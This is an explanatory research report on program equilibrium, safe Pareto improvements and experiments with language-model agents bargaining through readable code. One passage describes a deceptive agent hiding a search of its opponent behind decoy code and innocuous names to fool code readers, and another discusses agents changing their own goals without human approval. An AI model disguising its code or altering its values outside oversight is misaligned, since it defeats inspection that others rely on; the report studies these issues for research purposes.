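- Players are certain that a program that never renegotiates will respond to theirs just as it would to the default inside it.
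- Players are certain that if they add a projection, the others' acceptable sets will not change, except perhaps to include some of the added outcomes.

The proof first treats every program as one that renegotiates. A program that doesn't renegotiate can be treated as one whose acceptable set is always empty, which doesn't change the results because of the third condition.

Player 1's extended program does at least as well as the original against any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might have submitted. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, the overlap and the result stay the same. If it accepts some of them, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the original result. By transitivity, player 1 then does at least as well as before. Because this holds for each of those programs, the exact probabilities player 1 assigns to them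 don't matter.

The last step considers what happens when both players extend their programs. Suppose that the result (u₁, u₂) still left someone below the PMM. Both acceptable sets would then contain a projection of this result, and the two projections share the outcome

( max(u₁, PMM₁), max(u₂, PMM₂) ).

The programs would have moved to that outcome or a better one, which contradicts the assumption that they stopped at (u₁, u₂). The proof for more players follows the same steps.

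Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton write in their July 2024 summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, that Yudkowsky's method of responding to unfair demands also guarantees the PMM if every player uses it. The theorem adds an argument that each player has a reason to use such a method, even if the players don't agree on what is fair.

### What the guarantee is worth

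The projections can be worked through for all three games, starting from the outcome in which each player takes the more aggressive course:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Scheduling Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default programs | Both defect | Both dare | Each insists on own slot |
| Default payoffs | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Payoffs if both add projections | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Minimax point | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3/7, 3/7) |
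| Efficient equal payoffs | (2, 2) | (6, 6) | (2, 2) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee adds nothing, because the PMM is (0, 0) and 0 is already the lowest payoff in the table. A program that always defects secures 1. From mutual defection, player 1's projection fixes player 2's payoff at max(1, 0) = 1 and runs from (1, 1) to (2.5, 1). Player 2's projection runs from (1, 1) to (1, 2.5). The two meet at (1, 1), the mutual defection payoff. Players could write programs that renegotiate from there to mutual cooperation, but the theorem gives them no reason to.

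In Chicken, the guaranteed payoff of 2 is no more than a driver could secure by swerving. But a driver who dares and renegotiates still gets 2 if both dare, and keeps the chance of 7 that swerving gives up. The gain is clearest in the Scheduling Game, where each player gets more than twice what they could secure alone, though still only half of what a fair coin toss would give them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiating again from the new outcome need not close the rest of the gap. Their result covers bargaining problems, in which no two players can get their best payoffs at once. For any number of rounds and any margin, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's conditions and lead the players to finish within that margin of the PMM. This can happen even though both players gain in every round.

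Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds, starting from (1, 1), and player 1 expects player 2 to concede steadily and accept almost (3, 1) by the end. Player 1 then has reason to offer as little as possible. If both players hold such beliefs about each other and each raises the other's maximum payoff by 0.01 per round, they finish at (1.1, 1.1), even though (2, 2) was available throughout. Smaller steps would leave them even closer to (1, 1).

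### A gap in the argument

The most important condition is that players do not expect to be punished for accepting more outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by holding player 2's set of acceptable outcomes fixed. Player 1's projection then adds no outcome that is better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the original result. But player 2 might choose a different set after taking the projection into account.

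Suppose player 2 can settle for (2, 2), which player 1's program is sure to accept, or insist on (1, 3), which the program accepts with probability p. Without a fallback, a failed negotiation leads to (0, 0), so insisting earns player 2 an average of 3p, which is more than 2 only if p is above 2/3. With a fallback of (1, 1), insisting earns an average of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above 1/2. When p is between 1/2 and 2/3, offering the fallback therefore leads player 2 to insist rather than settle, which lowers player 1's payoff from a sure 2 to a sure 1.

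DiGiovanni acknowledges this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni and colleagues did their work, and credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing it out. The extended program offers the fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the algorithm needs reworking. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that do not bargain harder because of it. An opponent who did so would lose the fallback, and with it the reason for bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects the change to be straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

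The theorem still follows from its conditions, but the correction weakens the case that players facing the published algorithm would hold the beliefs the theorem requires.

### Ties, private information and shared rules

Even with those beliefs, the theorem shows only that adding the projection never makes a player worse off. If player 1 is certain that player 2 will accept none of the added outcomes, adding them makes no difference, and the original programs that earn (0, 0) remain a subjective equilibrium. To get a guarantee, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player chooses the larger set.

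One could object that adding only one's own favourite outcome never hurts either, so player 1 might add only (3, 1). They reply that player 1 would still have no reason to leave out the rest of the projection. The tie also disappears if player 1 thinks there is some probability r that player 2 accepts (1, 1) when they would otherwise get nothing. Accepting it too is then worth r to player 1 on average, so no tie-breaking is necessary. The tie-breaking assumption therefore matters mostly for players who are certain that the other side will not compromise.

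The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. To compute a projection, a program must know which outcomes give the other player exactly their PMM payoff. If only player 2 knew how much they valued a meeting in slot 1, they could exaggerate that value to claim a higher fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues think programs that conditionally reveal private information could extend the result to such cases, but they leave this to future work.

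DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have little reason to hold out for a particular selection rule, even though one rule may favour player 1 and another player 2. If two programs would reach an outcome under one rule, they could also reach it under any other by naming sets that have only that outcome in common. A player who dislikes a rule can therefore offset it by adjusting their acceptable set. Both players must still use the same rule, just as users of Tennenholtz's program must write in the same language.

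A renegotiation program has to recognise other renegotiation programs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it can do so from their text. If two programmers implement the same idea differently, their programs might not recognise each other and so fail to benefit from it, much as Howard's program failed to recognise a copy of itself with extra spaces.

Macé and colleagues also require that everyone know the commitments are credible and that the players commit independently of each other. Players commit independently if they either regard their own choice as negligible evidence about what the others will choose or ignore such evidence. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument does not seem to need independent commitments. That still needs checking, because a player who commits first and announces it may be able to influence the others.

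### When a safety net makes players bolder

An SPI improves the result for any given pair of default programs. It may also change which defaults the players choose. Suppose that two drivers in Chicken know that if both dare, their programs will renegotiate from (0, 0) to the PMM:

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 2, 2 |

If the other driver swerves, a driver now gets 7 by daring and 6 by swerving. If the other driver dares, both choices give 2, so neither driver has a reason to swerve any longer. When both dare, each gets 2, less than half the expected payoff of 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. The PMM is what a player gets by giving in completely, so once it is guaranteed, a failed negotiation leaves a player no worse off than giving in.

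DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. He notes that others may refuse to take part in an SPI if they expect it to encourage higher demands. The agenda discusses two conditions that might reassure them. Under participation independence, a player makes the same demands as if the other had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, a player makes the same demands as if they had known beforehand that the other would not.

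The drivers meet only the first condition. They choose their programs independently, so neither driver's default depends on whether the other's program actually renegotiates. But a driver who had known that the other's program would not renegotiate might have swerved for fear of a crash. Participation independence is enough for DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem, given their assumptions about beliefs. Whether players should also insist on foreknowledge independence is an open question. The Chicken example suggests they should if they want the SPI to leave them better off than they would have been without it.

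### Reasons not to take part

The research agenda identifies three risks that could put a player off an SPI:

- The other side takes part and bargains harder as a result.
- The other side stays out and bargains harder against players who are willing to take part.
- The two sides insist on different SPIs.

Players can address the first risk by making their participation conditional on the other side's demands. The second is harder to address, because the conditions in an SPI don't bind a player who stays out of it. This risk would matter less if players set their demands by reading each other's programs in detail. But they may prefer to use only rough information, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs, because reading in detail could leave them open to exploitation. A player could then adopt a policy of demanding more from everyone who uses them. The projection addresses the third risk, but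 only for improvements up to the PMM.

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare an SPI with one default, in which the representatives play the original game as well as they can. Oesterheld has pointed out that beating this default does not show that an SPI is better than every other instruction the players could give. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this limitation by allowing any program to serve as the default.

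All of this relies on programs that can verify what another program would have done in different circumstances, such as whether it would have demanded less from an opponent that did not renegotiate. Surrogate goals may offer a simpler route, because other players would only have to verify that an agent has changed its goal. An agent that expects threats gives its successor a new goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. This is meant to make threats against the new goal slightly more effective, so that anyone making threats targets it instead. Carrying out such a threat does not harm the agent's original goal. However, this may work only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, the threats will target a goal it does not yet have, so it has less reason to keep its demands moderate.

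DiGiovanni worries that AI systems or their developers could rule out SPIs by accident. For example, two systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either could verify what the other had done. Or a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach a human. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and whether they reason correctly about SPIs after being given an explanation. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models help with some of the research but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material.

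## Experiments with agents that read each other's code

### Predicting what a program will do

People wrote the programs in the earlier sections and could work out in advance how those programs would behave. Since 2025, researchers have also had language models read and write programs for such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, begins with a code-reading test called SPARC, which uses 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the correct answer comes from running the strategy.

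OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. It still scored 84.2% after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the names. Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small scored 40.2% when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. All the models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

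Program games require more than SPARC tests, because SPARC's opponent is fixed and a model never has to predict a program that is itself reading another program. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to resolve that circular case.

### Programs that models write for each other

In the main experiment, each player is an agent running Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The agent describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a Python program, which plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. While it plays, the program can search and parse the opponent's current code. After the match, each agent sees the other's program and the results, and writes a new program for the next match. Each run has ten matches, and each pairing of agents has ten runs.

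Mutual cooperation pays 3 a round, mutual defection 1, and exploitation 5 to the exploiter and 0 to the victim. For a whole match, the benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Pareto meet minimum | 0 |
| Minimax, and every Nash or correlated equilibrium without code reading | 10 |
| Mutual cooperation | 30 |

The equilibrium payoff is only 10 because the players know which round is the last.

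Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some that they could mislead the opponent if it helped. All three types earned most when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show the average payoffs in a chart without printing the values, so it is unclear exactly where the results fall between 10 and 30.

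The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond only to the opponent's past moves. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each, but they are not quite a program equilibrium, because a player who switched to a program that defects in the last round would get 27 + 5 = 32. Tennenholtz's construction would prevent this by punishing any change in the program's text. The agents' cooperation therefore came more from repeated play and from revising programs between matches than from conditions on the opponent's code.

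The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The programs grew more complex over most of the run. One deceptive agent planned to hide a one-step search of its opponent's replies behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy but ran the search under harmless-sounding names. Access to the code is less of a safeguard if readers judge a program by the names in it, although the results with scrambled names suggest that good models do not depend on them much.

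In a smaller experiment, two agents running DeepSeek-V3 were told to cooperate with programs similar to their own, but could not agree on a program text beforehand. Over ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. With the payoffs above, they averaged between 2.71 and 2.86 a round, depending on how often their defections coincided. That is close to the efficient payoff of 3 and far above the minimax payoff of 1. Exact copy-matching would probably have failed, because the agents wrote their programs independently. Since the agents were told to look for similarity, the result shows that the model can write cooperative programs, but it doesn't show whether a self-interested player would choose to submit them.

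### Cooperation and deception in evolving populations

To see which type of agent would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. If xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, it changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the population),

so types that earn more than average become more common.

In the Coin Game, the plain score maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, and which one prevailed depended on the starting mixture. Similarly, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be program equilibria.

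Stability here means only that neither of the other two types can invade. Some other program might still do better, and the population may not earn an efficient payoff. The three types are also the same model given different instructions, and another model might follow those instructions differently.

### When one outcome is best for everyone

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use language models to find good pairs of programs. Their method takes turns between two players:

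1. Hold one player's program fixed and show its text to the model.
2. Have the model write a program for the other player.
3. Run the new program, and give the model any error messages and the results of play as written feedback.
4. After several revisions, swap the players' roles.

At the end, the method returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total payoff. The model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished programs do not read each other during play.

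Lin and colleagues tested the method with o4-mini on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the first, the players get 2, 1 or 3 each for matching on one of three actions, and nothing otherwise. The second, the Climbing Game, is riskier:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The model's programs reached the best outcome in both games almost immediately, for totals of 6 and 22:

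| | Matching game | Climbing Game |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax point | (6/11, 6/11) | (66/47, 0) |
| Pure Nash equilibria | 1, 2 or 3 each | 7 or 11 each |
| Pareto meet minimum | (3, 3) | (11, 11) |
| Payoffs reached | (3, 3) | (11, 11) |

In the third game, two outcomes pay 10 each and a mismatch carries a penalty. The programs settled on one of the two outcomes after a single update, which is unsurprising because a player who can read a fixed program only has to match it.

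In a harder task, two agents had to collect food on a grid, and each item required both to act at the same time. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average score was unstable and fell in later steps. Some programs did not run.

None of these tasks involves a conflict over which efficient outcome to choose. When payoffs are identical, both players like the same outcome best, so the PMM is the highest payoff in the game. The method also relies on this agreement when it returns the pair with the highest total. In Chicken or the Scheduling Game, a high total could leave one player with much less than the other, and that player would have no reason to accept the pair.

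### Learning agents and the trouble with Chicken

This conflict had appeared in earlier experiments. In *Learning in Two-Player Games between Transparent Opponents* (2020), Adrian Hutter studied agents that could predict how the other would respond to them. To stop the predictions from going on forever, each agent had a small probability of acting without looking at its opponent, as ε-grounded FairBot does. The agents also took into account how their own changes would affect what the other learned next. They reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each tried to get the other to give way, and they sometimes ended up with the worst outcome for both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as showing that transparent learners do not converge to cooperative equilibria, which fits the results for Chicken but not those for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

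Programs written by people have also struggled. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A tournament the following year gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents.

Another approach gives agents less to read. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and others let each agent see only a single number measuring how much the two agents differ. They found that agents could learn to cooperate through simple learning methods. They did not settle how to obtain such a number for real agents, a question later work has taken up. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026)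 found that greater transparency raised cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

### Telling language models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that the other player's decision-making was similar to theirs by a given percentage. The models then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section of this report, where the minimax payoff is 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

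Six of the models moved from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. In their written reasoning, they often calculated average payoffs by assuming that the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields 2s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better if s is above ½. This calculation treats a player's own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. GPT-5.4 mini instead took the other player's action as given and defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and stopped at higher levels.

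Kundu and colleagues next calculated actual similarity scores for five of the models. They either compared the models' answers to sets of test questions or had one model rate another's answers and reasoning. When the models played with these scores, their average payoff depended heavily on the method:

| Source of the score | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Agreement on very hard academic questions | 1.02 |
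| Agreement on moral questions | 1.73 |
| Ratings of each other's reasoning on a personality test | 1.80 |

The best methods therefore recovered 70% to 80% of the gap between minimax and mutual cooperation. But the source of a score had little effect on the models' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses. A similarity score also doesn't bind players to cooperate, so a player can still defect against a trusting opponent and get 3. If the player were a program, an opponent that could read its code would see that it was written to defect.

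Five of the models also played a version of Chicken. If both drivers give way, each gets 0. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1, and a crash costs both 10. The minimax point and the PMM are both (−1, −1), while the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time, pays −0.1 each. Without a similarity score, the models mostly played this equilibrium. With one, most of them always gave way, which is efficient and pays 0 each. (A public coin that decides who gives way would also average 0, so a correlated equilibrium can do equally well in this version.)

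The exception came at very low similarity scores. Gemma 4 always went straight when told that the other player was 0% similar. One of its reasons was that a completely different player would do the opposite. But both players see the same score, so two players who reasoned this way would crash and get −10 each, the mutual punishment payoff.

Even perfect similarity only partly solves the problem of choosing an outcome. It works in this version of Chicken because both drivers can do well by taking the same action. In the Scheduling Game, two players who reason identically will both insist on their own favourite slot or both defer to the other's, and either way they miss each other. Without a shared coin, the most two such players can get is 1 each, which equals the PMM and is half the payoff of the efficient lottery.

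### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces programs with short documents in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has a sum of 60 and either splits it equally with a recipient or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document implies. The players then swap roles. Utility is ln(1 + amount), so over the two rounds each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both keep everything. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

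These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The minimax payoff is 4.11, which is also the only equilibrium payoff when players cannot read each other's strategies. Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies, each of which met all nine, including itself. The totals give these averages:

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Average payoff per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 6.56 |
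| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those it considers too generous | 6.56 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 6.41 |
| Generous | Everyone | 5.34 |
| Selfish | No one | 4.49 |

Mirror thus closed 89% of the gap between minimax and mutual sharing. The best strategies were again conditional, like CliqueBot and FairBot, but did not need matching texts or formal proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings of dictator and recipient and agreed with the original decision in 79 and 78 cases, respectively.

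When two players each share only with those who would share with them, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies. The judging model also determines which of these outcomes occurs, and here it selected sharing. A different judge could select taking, so part of the cooperation comes from the judge and not from the documents.

Two of the cooperative strategies also failed to cooperate with each other. The coalition takes from players who are generous to everyone, because such players support those who only take. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from a generous player. When the two meet, they take from each other and get only their minimax payoffs.

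To see which strategies would survive, Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations. About 80% ended with Mirror, the coalition and another conditional cooperator in equal proportions, and generous players almost disappeared. The rest ended with Chivalry, generous players and others who share with them. Nearly all players share in both populations, so both come close to the efficient payoff. The conflict is over which rule to enforce, even though the underlying game has an obvious cooperative outcome.

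### Mediators and contracts that everyone can see

Agents can also choose a commitment together instead of each writing their own. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a version of the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In one condition, each model proposes a mediator, a public rule that acts for the players who delegate to it, based on who has delegated. The models vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner. A mediator could, for example, cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. This resembles CliqueBot, but players don't need to write identical texts because they vote on a mediator.

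In another condition, the models propose and vote on a contract that requires payments between players based on their actions. A contract takes effect only if the players accept it.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In all four games, the first of these is the minimax point as well as a Nash equilibrium, and the second is efficient. The scores therefore show how much of the gap between them the models closed:

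| Condition | Average over all pairings | After evolutionary selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Showing players one another's records while they changed partners helped less, giving an average of 0.32. The average fell to 0.23 when the records also covered past partners' own histories.

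Much of the shortfall with mediators came from GPT-4o, which averaged 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each averaged about 0.86. Selection removed the weaker players, so the last column shows results for populations that had adapted to the mechanism.

The contracts created some conflict over how to divide the gains. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than equal cooperation would give it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude could be "overly nice" in this setting. Players' payoffs can therefore differ widely even when the group average is high, although here both models still did better than minimax on average.

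How agents write down a commitment may also affect cooperation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language models that negotiate terms before a game of movement and trade. In some versions, a program enforces the contract. In another, the contract stays in ordinary language, and a model acting as judge interprets it at the time of enforcement. Comparing these versions could help show whether commitments must be as exact as code to support cooperation.

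### The Pareto meet minimum remains untested

No published experiment appears to test DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee directly, and most of the games above could not be used to test it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the PMM is the lowest payoff in the table, so every result meets it. In the common-payoff games, the PMM equals the best payoff, and reaching it requires coordination but no bargaining. Chicken is more informative because a crash falls below the PMM, but neither Hutter nor Kundu and colleagues gave the players a way to renegotiate after a clash. A direct test would need a game like the Scheduling Game, where the PMM is above minimax, and agents that decide for themselves whether to submit a program with the extra acceptable outcomes.

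In the closest experiment, from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. An opponent who would have threatened to spend money on harming the agent's owner could then threaten to burn the same amount of money instead, which does the owner no harm.

The difficulty is getting a model to respond the same way to both threats. It might give in less often to the second threat because that threat is harmless, and the opponent would then have a reason to go back to the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods on 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and an equally costly harmless one. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than training it on examples. A three-step procedure did about as well as training and had the fewest side effects on the model's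 other behaviour. In this procedure, the model detects a harmless (surrogate) threat, translates it into a harmful one, and then responds to the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals. The fourth method adds training for the translation step.

The experiment addresses a practical requirement of safe Pareto improvements, that an agent should bargain just as it would have without one. But the threats are written scenarios, so no opponent reads the agent's program and adapts to it. The experiment therefore does not show whether opponents would trust the surrogate goal, or whether they would make more threats because of it.
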